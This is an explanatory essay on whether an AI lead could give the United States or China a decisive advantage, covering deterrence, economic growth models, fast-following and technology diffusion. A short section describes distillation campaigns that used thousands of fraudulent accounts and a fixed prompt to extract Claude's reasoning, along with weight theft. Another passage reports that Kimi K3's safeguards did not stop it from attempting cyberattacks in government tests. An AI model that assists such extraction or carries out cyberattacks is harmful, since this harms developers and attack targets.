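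The deeper disagreement is about what powers one may assume an AI could have. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could take control of the minds of generals and leaders, but he thinks policy can't be discussed sensibly if any imaginable power is allowed. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They say that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a deterrent are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

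Fearon's argument is more convincing when the lead is a matter of months, since the leader would need huge numbers of sensors, drones and interceptors before the enemy responded. It is weaker if the leader gains the equivalent of several decades. Even partial success could be dangerous, however long the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI merely seemed able to locate hidden weapons, nuclear powers would move closer to hair-trigger alert and take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

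### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that AGI, together with robots, would let an economy turn output into more workers. More workers produce more output, so growth could get faster as the economy gets bigger. The essay illustrates this with a simple formula:

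Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time in years, and k sets the speed. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country has 60 per cent of world output and all the others together have 40 per cent, and they initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year. The leader's share rises to 69 per cent after ten years, 86 per cent after 15 and 93 per cent after 16. A few months later the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible in a real economy, so how far the leader pulls ahead depends on how much growth occurs before it hits physical limits.

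Trade changes the result because the United States has about a quarter of world output. If all countries got AGI together, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Forethought thinks the leader could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if the American economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce a little over 70 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

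Physical capital takes time to grow. The essay estimates that the world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of it could pass that total in nine months if its capital doubled every month. But the essay cites an estimate that capital would double only about once a year just after AGI, so the same growth would take almost nine years. A later note adds that much faster doubling is more plausible if AI research has already produced something well beyond AGI.

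The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. For example, AI might tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. A reader commenting on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* posted to the discussion forum LessWrong replies that spying and leaks happen at human speed, so they could not keep up with an economy advancing 100 times as fast as usual.

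The essay deliberately ignores the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, and it leaves open what the winner could do with its wealth. If Fearon is right, a country with 99 per cent of world output still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed country with the other 1 per cent. The richer country could offer bribes, cut off trade and claim resources in space, which might make its economic lead permanent. It could also keep working on missile defence for as long as it liked.

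### Factories and armed forces

Someone who is sure that AGI will decide the contest should still care who has more factories, because many of the ways AI could give one country decisive power depend on manufacturing. Drone swarms, missile defences and a strike on nuclear forces all require manufacturing on a huge scale, as well as armed forces that know how to use the equipment. To outgrow the rest of the world, an economy needs robots, power stations and machines to make more of them. An engineered disease needs only a laboratory. A cyberattack needs mainly chips and models, but it also needs an army or air force behind it to keep the victim from recovering.

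A lead in AI can make up for a smaller industrial base, but this takes time. If robots let every country double its factories each year, an AI leader that starts with a third as many factories as its rival needs a head start of about 19 months to draw level. If factories double every three months, it needs about five. A six-month lead in AI therefore outweighs a threefold disadvantage in manufacturing only if factories can multiply very quickly.

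Aschenbrenner's argument relies on manufacturing, since he expects robot factories to produce billions of drones. He also thinks China is better than the United States at building things. In the decade before he wrote, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He presents this ability as an advantage in building data centres, but it would be just as useful for making weapons. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect may be on defence industries, and that success there will depend more on how well governments and societies organise themselves than on the AI.

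### Why a rival might strike first

If a lead in AI looked likely to become decisive, a rival would have reason to attack before it did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a system of deterrence based on this incentive, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres, and knowing this would deter every state from trying.

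Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence would delay superintelligence without preventing it. Bombing a data centre does not stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better chips, and eventually a country could train dangerous AI without a large, visible site. They add that AI companies may become so good at security that sabotage no longer works, which would leave missiles as the only threat. A government might then misjudge what was going on inside a site and bomb the wrong one. Deterrence also depends on shared beliefs, because a state that does not think superintelligence is decisive or dangerous will not expect anyone to go to war over it.

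The main reply is that delay is valuable because it gives researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to reach an agreement. An unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell which course is more likely to do so.

It is unclear whether governments would attack. Rendall and colleagues think many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. In another chapter of the Perry World House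 volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations of AGI matter more here than its actual capabilities. He adds that China might not want to attack, and might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and follow close behind.

Timing makes the decision harder. In Sytsma's economic model, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. If the same is true of sabotage, the best time to act is before there is good evidence that the lead will be decisive, and a government that waits for that evidence may act too late.

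Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a clear lead in AI and then use it to impose safety rules on the rest of the world. Rendall and colleagues point out that this plan assumes China would not attack while it was falling behind, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting the rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses.

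## Whether rivals could copy the leader quickly

Most routes to decisive power take time, so the leader's research lead has to last. It won't last long if rivals are good at fast-following, which means reaching a new capability soon after it appears by imitating, stealing or rediscovering it. Chinese developers have usually done this in under a year.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index and uses it to compare each country's best models over time. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

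The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from exam marking, which uses one set of answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ−δ)))

so it has an even chance when the two are equal. From 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), CAISI estimated that V4 was about as able as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

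In DeepSeek's own results, V4 looked as good as American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between those results and CAISI's. On questions from a public mathematics contest, V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance. Questions from public tests can also end up in developers' training data.

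People in political debates often quote shorter lags. In 2025, David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, put the lag at three to six months. Alvin Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society paper, says it has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, but he doesn't explain how he measured it.

The estimates spread even further apart in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only two American models, both very recent. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. But K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments'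 AI institutes, found that the best American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while K3 did so in none.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is a difference in test scores and can't be read as months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a gap of 6 per cent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3 per cent in October. Such gaps shrink when both countries' models approach full marks, even if one country's models are still much better at harder tasks.

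For hacking and long programming tasks, which matter most to the argument for a decisive advantage, the estimates of a seven- or eight-month lag are more believable than those of two or three months. The lag may also be growing again. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months, with Chinese laboratories under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

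### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a more capable model a huge number of tasks, saves its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission. The most useful training material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which American companies try to hide.

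In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

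The US government made a broader charge in September. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes an advisory in which three agencies, including the FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

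China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and said that distillation "is a common practice" at AI companies everywhere, including American ones, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found that some independent researchers also saw little evidence for the charge against K3, and that some of them pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Graylin thinks distillation can't explain most Chinese progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers.

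Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Still, its account is detailed, and the ministry's response that everyone distils does not deny the accusation. It is much less clear how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures this. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to use Fable 5's answers in training K3. That is long enough to improve a model late in training but probably too short to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

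A company that distils a rival's model therefore still needs a strong model of its own to start from, and the chips and skill to train it. It also needs access to the rival's model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public.

### Stealing the weights

A model's weights are the file of parameters that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's permission, remove its safeguards and train it further. The file is large but easy to move. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of K3 is 2.8 terabytes, which takes a little over six hours to transfer on an ordinary gigabit connection.

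Graylin thinks it is almost impossible to secure software and know-how. He mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, and an accidental leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These examples are weaker than they seem, because a person can use a model without having its weights, and Claude Code is separate from the models it runs on. But weights have leaked before. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

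Stealing the leader's model closes the gap immediately, but the gap can reopen. About 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to hold one copy of a K3-sized model, but automating AI research would require running a huge number of copies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) puts America's AI computing infrastructure at about ten times China's. In the growth model described earlier, with λ at 0.75, a country with the same software as the leader and a tenth of the computing power does research at about 18 per cent of the leader's pace, so it would soon need to steal the next model too. This is why people who want to slow followers down often favour chip controls.

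### Papers, staff and rediscovery

Published research is the cheapest way to catch up. Abiri cites estimates that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, so a developer who waited two years paid about a tenth as much, though the leaders had built better models by then. Rivals also learn less from papers when the leader stops publishing them. Graylin says that Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with their major models, while the leading American models are closed, so American companies now do some of the copying. The American company Cursor said that it had trained its own advanced coding model, which turned out to be an adapted version of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

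Staff hired from a rival bring knowledge that seldom appears in papers, such as which promising ideas failed and how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. This can save a laboratory months of failed experiments. By Graylin's count, about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, so Chinese companies have many people to recruit. But each person knows only part of how a model was made, and the new employer still has to pay for the training run.

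A rival can also find the same ideas independently. This takes the most computing power, because the rival has to run many of the failed experiments itself, but it needs no access to the leader. Knowing that something is possible also makes it easier to find. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China is strong because it has dozens of capable laboratories, so its progress doesn't depend on any one. Few people had heard of DeepSeek before its success in early 2025, and according to Graylin, neither government knew much about its innovations.

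### How soon others matched Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos Preview attracted attention in the spring of 2026 for its hacking ability, and Anthropic kept it from the general public. Within weeks, as Graylin notes, new benchmarks showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, did about as well. OpenAI probably got there through its own work rather than by copying, since Mythos was so new and restricted. OpenAI had similar resources to Anthropic's and was working on the same problems.

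Chinese developers took longer. The British and American institutes tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable public American models had done so six and seven times. No one defended the simulated network, so these results don't show that any of the models could break into a well-protected company.

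Only Anthropic had this ability for a matter of weeks, but the United States was still well ahead of China about three months later. Mythos is therefore evidence that one company's lead over its rivals can be short, but not that the US lead over China is short.

### Why past lags may mislead

The measured lag is the time between public releases. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company matches it seven months after release, the Chinese company was ten months behind, minus any time it held back its own model. If capability grows tenfold a year, a leader seven months ahead has 3.8 times the follower's capability, and a leader ten months ahead has 6.8 times.

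A leader that expected an intelligence explosion might keep its best models to itself. Followers could then no longer distil them, and would learn less about which ideas had worked. They could still steal the weights, which would be more valuable than before. The leader would lose the income from selling access to its best models, so withholding them would be easier for a company with patient investors or government backing.

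Faster research can also widen the gap in ability without lengthening the lag in months. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, were an average of four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones. It also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which gaining 8 points takes about seven months. If closed models gained those 8 points in four months, they were improving faster than the longer trend, and a short lag in months corresponded to a fairly large difference in ability.

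But better AI also speeds up followers. Alibaba distilled Claude, and Anthropic says the company also used Claude to help with research on the design of its own models. As long as leading companies sell AI that is good at AI research, their rivals can use it to catch up.

### Whether speed becomes lasting position

Abiri, a law professor, argues against dropping safety rules to get ahead. Doing so makes sense only if a temporary burst of speed turns into a lasting lead, which he doubts. He argues that the gap closed despite the advantages that others expect to preserve the lead, namely the cost of data centres, controls on chip exports, and the difficulty of switching from one company's AI to another's. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, and Chinese companies $9.3 billion. Yet on a website where people vote for the better of two answers, the top American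 model's lead over the top Chinese model fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

Those votes mostly reflect how good a model is at conversation, and the private tests from 2026 show a much larger gap in harder work. Abiri's argument also holds only if takeoff lasts longer than the lead. If takeoff is shorter, the leader might reach superintelligence first and use it to stop anyone from catching up. Evidence from the past few years is of little use in judging that case.

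### If copying is easy

Sullivan and Feldman treat ease of copying as a separate question, and it matters even to someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming. If rivals can get equivalent AI within months, being first provides only a short period of safety. A government then has to assume that other countries, and eventually criminals, will have AI nearly as good as the best. The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the institutes' tests, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. The institute had earlier estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier.

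Defenders can use those months to find and fix weaknesses with the best models before attackers have anything similar. Hospitals, power companies and government offices can do this only if they have the models and people who know how to use them, so resilience depends partly on diffusion. If copying is easy, how well a country uses AI in its factories and armed forces also matters more, because its rivals will soon have models that are just as good.

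## How general-purpose technologies shift power between countries

People who expect AI to resemble electricity think a country gains power relative to its rivals when a technology with many uses spreads through its economy sooner and more thoroughly than through theirs. They think it matters much less who invented the technology. Their evidence comes mostly from the industrial revolutions since the 18th century.

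### Why the gains come late

A general-purpose technology, in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's sense, prompts further inventions in the industries that use it, so most of the gains depend on people other than the inventor. A manufacturer has little reason to design a small, cheap electric motor until factories want one, and factory owners have little reason to redesign their machinery until such a motor exists. Neither side gets the full benefit of investing first, so both tend to invest too little and too late.

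American factories are the standard example. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how, in a 19th-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and the whole system turned all day even if only one machine was in use. A breakdown could stop the entire factory.

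Electricity changed this in three steps:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. They divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft, so they could switch off one group while the others ran.
3. They put a motor on every machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, and put up lighter buildings that did not have to hold heavy shafts.

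The biggest gains came with the last step. By 1929, about 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, such motors supplied about 78 per cent of the power for factory machinery. In Devine's figures, output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by only 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919, then by 72 per cent over the next ten years.

The economist Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper. In a passage quoted in *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*, he attributes it largely to the cost of scrapping factories that still worked. David was trying to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow put it in 1987, one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argues more generally that a new general-purpose technology needs new buildings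 and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits, and that putting these in place usually takes "decades, rather than years". He adds that success is not guaranteed, because firms can spend years on approaches that fail.

Newer studies with more detailed data find faster gains. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, compares individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and finds that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. *Powering Up productivity* compares industries across American counties from 1890 to 1940 and describes the gains in output per worker as "rapid and long-lasting", contrary to the usual account.

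These findings are consistent with slow national growth if each factory gained soon after it converted but few converted each year. For example, if a factory's output rises by 30 per cent as soon as it converts, and 2 per cent of factories convert each year, total output is only 6 per cent higher after ten years. Many owners also had good reason to wait. Devine cites an engineer who calculated in 1891 that steam was still usually cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power.

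### Ding's theory of great powers

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied this history to competition between countries in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues against the leading-sector theory, which an IMF review of the book (2024) associates with historians such as Paul Kennedy. In that theory, the country that first masters a disruptive technology dominates the new industry around it, collects most of the profits and uses them to overtake its rivals. Ding thinks the gains from any one industry are too small to explain why some countries rose so far. A general-purpose technology can raise productivity in nearly all industries, so he looks at how widely each country used it.

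The first industrial revolution does little to show which theory is right, because Britain led both in new industries, such as cotton textiles, and in the wider use of machinery. Ding argues that the wider use mattered more. Britain had a large class of mechanics and engineers who could adapt machines to one trade after another. Many of them learned at mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people.

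In the second industrial revolution, in the late 19th century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the American spread of machine tools. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars could all use these tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American firms also applied basic chemical processes in many industries, although Germans had made more of the discoveries.

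Japan is the best test because the leading-sector theory predicts the wrong outcome there. Japan did not overtake the United States, although many people expected it to in the 1980s, when Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry. Computers spread more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, including in service industries, and American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s.

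Ding explains these differences mainly by what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, courses and professional bodies that give large numbers of people the engineering skills to use a technology. A few scientists can invent something, but a hospital or a furniture factory needs ordinary engineers who know how to make it work there. Evening lectures provided this training in the first industrial revolution, and university degrees in computer science provided it in the third.

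Ding accepts all of this and still thinks the United States is ahead in AI, because he judges it better placed than China to train people in AI and spread their skills across its economy.

### A numerical example

In the earlier example of countries A and B, B may have had more firms using AI only because it was the bigger country. Suppose instead that both have the same number of firms, all the same size. A's AI raises a firm's output by 20 per cent, but only 25 per cent of its firms use it. B's raises a firm's output by 15 per cent and 50 per cent of its firms use it. The gain in national output is the share of firms multiplied by the gain per firm:

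A: 25% × 20% = 5%

B: 50% × 15% = 7.5%

To catch up, A would need either to have an AI that raised output by 30 per cent or to get 37.5 per cent of its firms to use its current one.

A difference of 2.5 per cent of output does not make one country dominant, but Ding's theory concerns differences that last. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 3 per cent a year and the other 2 per cent, the first is 34 per cent larger after 30 years.

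Turning this wealth into power takes more time and a political decision. The United States had the world's largest economy by about 1890, but it kept a small army until it entered the First World War. The eventual shift in power was enormous, but it came much more slowly than the sudden dominance that believers in a decisive advantage expect.

### What reviewers dispute

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), reviewing Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in the journal *Asia Policy*, mostly agree with Ding that diffusion has had too little attention. They disagree with him about how much it explains and whether it helps anyone plan.

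David Kang doubts that we can learn much about technology from the Japanese case. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed about twice the income per person to match the size of the American economy, whereas China, with four times as many people as the United States, needs only a quarter. Kang also points to Ding's own figure that 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from using labour and capital more efficiently, which suggests that China is good at using technology.

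Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size. He favours the political scientist Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person. In the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's and its GDP per person 85 per cent, so its score was about 60 per cent of America's. China's GDP is around 65 per cent of America's, but its population is four times as large, so its score is only about a tenth of America's.

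This answers Kang's objection only if Beckley's measure is the right one. It penalises population so heavily that China would get a quarter of the American score even if the two economies were the same size. A country with an equal GDP could buy about as many missiles and data centres, so the measure probably understates China's ability to compete in AI. The objection also points to a wider problem with Ding's main argument, which relies on a few countries that differed in many ways besides their engineers. The United States, for instance, had far more land and raw materials than Germany.

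Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen also object that the theory should make clear in advance which institutions spread technology well. If we call a country's training system good because the technology spread there, the theory can explain any outcome. Ding concedes that he does not specify exactly which arrangements work, though he says their purpose has stayed the same. He also tests the link between software training and computer use across a larger group of countries. This helps answer the objection for computers but does not show what kind of training AI requires.

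Daniel Drezner similarly objects that a government has to bet on a technology before it knows whether the technology is general-purpose. Electricity is easy to recognize as one now, in hindsight. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many different fields mention a technology in their patents. Drezner also thinks the long delay is a problem for politicians, who would have to pay for training decades before it changed their country's position.

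*Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* tests part of the theory by comparing electricity's effect on manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early 20th century. It finds that electric power brought no general boost to productivity and that the gains varied widely between countries. This is evidence against the view that a general-purpose technology raises growth in every country that adopts it. The finding fits Ding's view that some countries use the same technology much better than others, but it does not show that engineering skills made the difference.

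### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for treating AI this way. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its large effects on the economy will take decades. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

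Narayanan and Kapoor treat the invention of new AI methods, the making of useful products, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A new model can appear in months, but a company still has to build a product with it, test it in real conditions and persuade customers to change how they work. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

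This view is about how fast organisations change, so a better model does not by itself refute it. A later clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), also warns readers against adopting the view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them.

Their position has moved somewhat since. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. The 2025 essay rejected a fast takeoff, while the new one treats AI that automates AI research as a possibility to take seriously and measure. But Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society.

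The "missing quadrant" is the part of a two-axis chart for people who take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles to using it. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but ignore the obstacles. Others know the obstacles well but want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. For example, if AI finds promising drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years. They say people should then ask how to make trials faster and more efficient, a question that most arguments about AI and medicine leave out.

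Governments can do more than wait for a technology to spread. Two countries with equally good AI could get very different results if one reformed its drug trials, building permits or professional licensing and the other did not. Ding's theory barely covers such reforms, and Drezner criticises it for leaving out the politics of who wins and loses from them.

### From use to output in 2026

The best evidence on this step comes from software, where people adopted AI early and output can be counted. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

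A simple formula shows how such a gap can arise. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

An increase of 180 per cent makes k equal to 2.8. Releases would then rise by 30 per cent if writing code made up about 36 per cent of the work of producing a release, and the rest was deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56 per cent. The study did not measure these shares, and some of the extra code may have been less useful, but the calculation shows why a very large gain in one task can have a modest effect on the final product.

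Company profits show a similar gap. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This measure is crude because it relies on managers' judgement and counts small and large effects the same. AI could also raise output without raising profits if competition forces companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices.

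National productivity figures do not show a boom either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, but respectable by historical standards. On a similar measure, David's figures imply growth of about 3.1 per cent a year from 1950 to 1972, and he gives 0.8 per cent a year from 1988 to 1996. Many things besides AI affect productivity, so we cannot tell from one year's figure how much AI contributed.

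All this fits David's account of the early spread of a technology, but it would also fit if AI never raised productivity much. People who believe in diffusion could explain weak figures for decades by saying that the gains will come later. A better test is whether firms that reorganise their work around AI pull ahead of those that only buy it, as factories with a motor on every machine did. If they don't, the comparison with electricity will look much weaker.

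### Could AI install itself?

AI able to do the work of an employee might also be able to redesign the workplace that adopts it, which electric motors could not do. This is the main reason to think that the history of electricity is a poor guide to AI. Wei and Solingen ask in their review whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers and so drives its own diffusion. Aschenbrenner expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on much like a new employee. It would read the company's documents, learn its software and start work, so the company would not have to rebuild anything first.

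The causes of delay that David and Ding describe would then be much weaker. Factory owners waited because they did not want to scrap buildings that still worked, but firms already have the computers and internet connections an AI employee would use. Countries took decades to train enough engineers, but once an AI has the right skills, every copy of it has them. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower competitors.

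One reply is that today's AI cannot yet reorganise a company, because the job is open-ended and has no correct answer to check against. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does such work and how well it does tasks with results that are easy to check. When they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But Anthropic's tests suggest that models are getting better at research judgement, and even an AI that needs some human direction could make installation much faster.

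The stronger reply is that many delays do not come from a shortage of skilled labour. An AI employee can prepare an application for a new power station in an afternoon, but a regulator still has to approve it and workers still have to build the station. Patients in a drug trial have to take the drug for months before anyone knows whether it is safe. A hospital must decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake, and a bank must decide which accounts it may touch. Managers and staff may also resist changes that would eliminate their jobs. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that AGI does not promise a bureaucracy without people, and as long as people run organisations, they will have to agree on what to change.

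These obstacles limit the gain, but it can still be large. In the formula above, if AI does half of all work ten times as fast and the other half does not speed up at all, output rises by about 82 per cent. That is more than the gain in output per hour that American factories made in the 1920s. If it took five years, the change would be much faster than the one electricity brought. The objection therefore refutes the claim that diffusion must take decades, at least for work that people do on computers. It is much less convincing for construction, medicine and manufacturing.

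Faster diffusion would also change which countries benefit. If AI supplies the engineering skills, a country gains less from having trained many engineers, the advantage Ding emphasises, and more from having enough chips to run millions of AI employees and laws that let firms use them. Being first to build such an AI would also help, but the advantage might not last. If a rival had an equivalent eight months later and installation took five years in both countries, the leader would be about 13 per cent of the way through when the rival began.

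## Measuring adoption, manufacturing and reach abroad

If AI is like electricity, the seven- or eight-month lag of Chinese models matters much less than how widely each country uses AI, how much its factories can make with it, and how far the rest of the world relies on its technology. The United States leads on some of these measures, China leads on others, and on a few the leader depends on the method of counting.

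### People who use AI

CSIS compares three surveys with conflicting results on whether AI adoption is higher in China or the United States. In July 2024 the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes found that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones, although a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. In March 2025 the consultancy McKinsey put adoption at 56 per cent in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America. In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 per cent in the United States.

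The surveys differ partly because they count different things. SAS asked about organisations, so a company with one small chatbot project counts as much as a company that uses AI everywhere. McKinsey's regions, Greater China and North America, are wider than the two countries, and its totals don't show how usage differs between the regions. In Greater China, 25 per cent of respondents regularly used AI only for work, compared with 15 per cent in North America. More North Americans used it both at work and in private (42 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in Greater China).

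By Microsoft's figures, the United States has the larger share of working-age people using AI, but China has more users. CSIS converts the figures to about 58 million users in the United States and 150 million in China. China's working-age population is more than four times as large, so China would have more users than the United States even if only 6 per cent of its working-age people used AI.

The share of people who use AI is usually a better guide to national productivity than the number of users. If AI raises each user's output by 10 per cent, and users are otherwise typical workers, output rises by 2.6 per cent in the United States and 1.5 per cent in China, even though China has 92 million more users. The number of users matters more to a company that sells AI, because each one is a possible customer and a source of data about what people want. It may also matter for invention, since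 more users will probably find more new uses.

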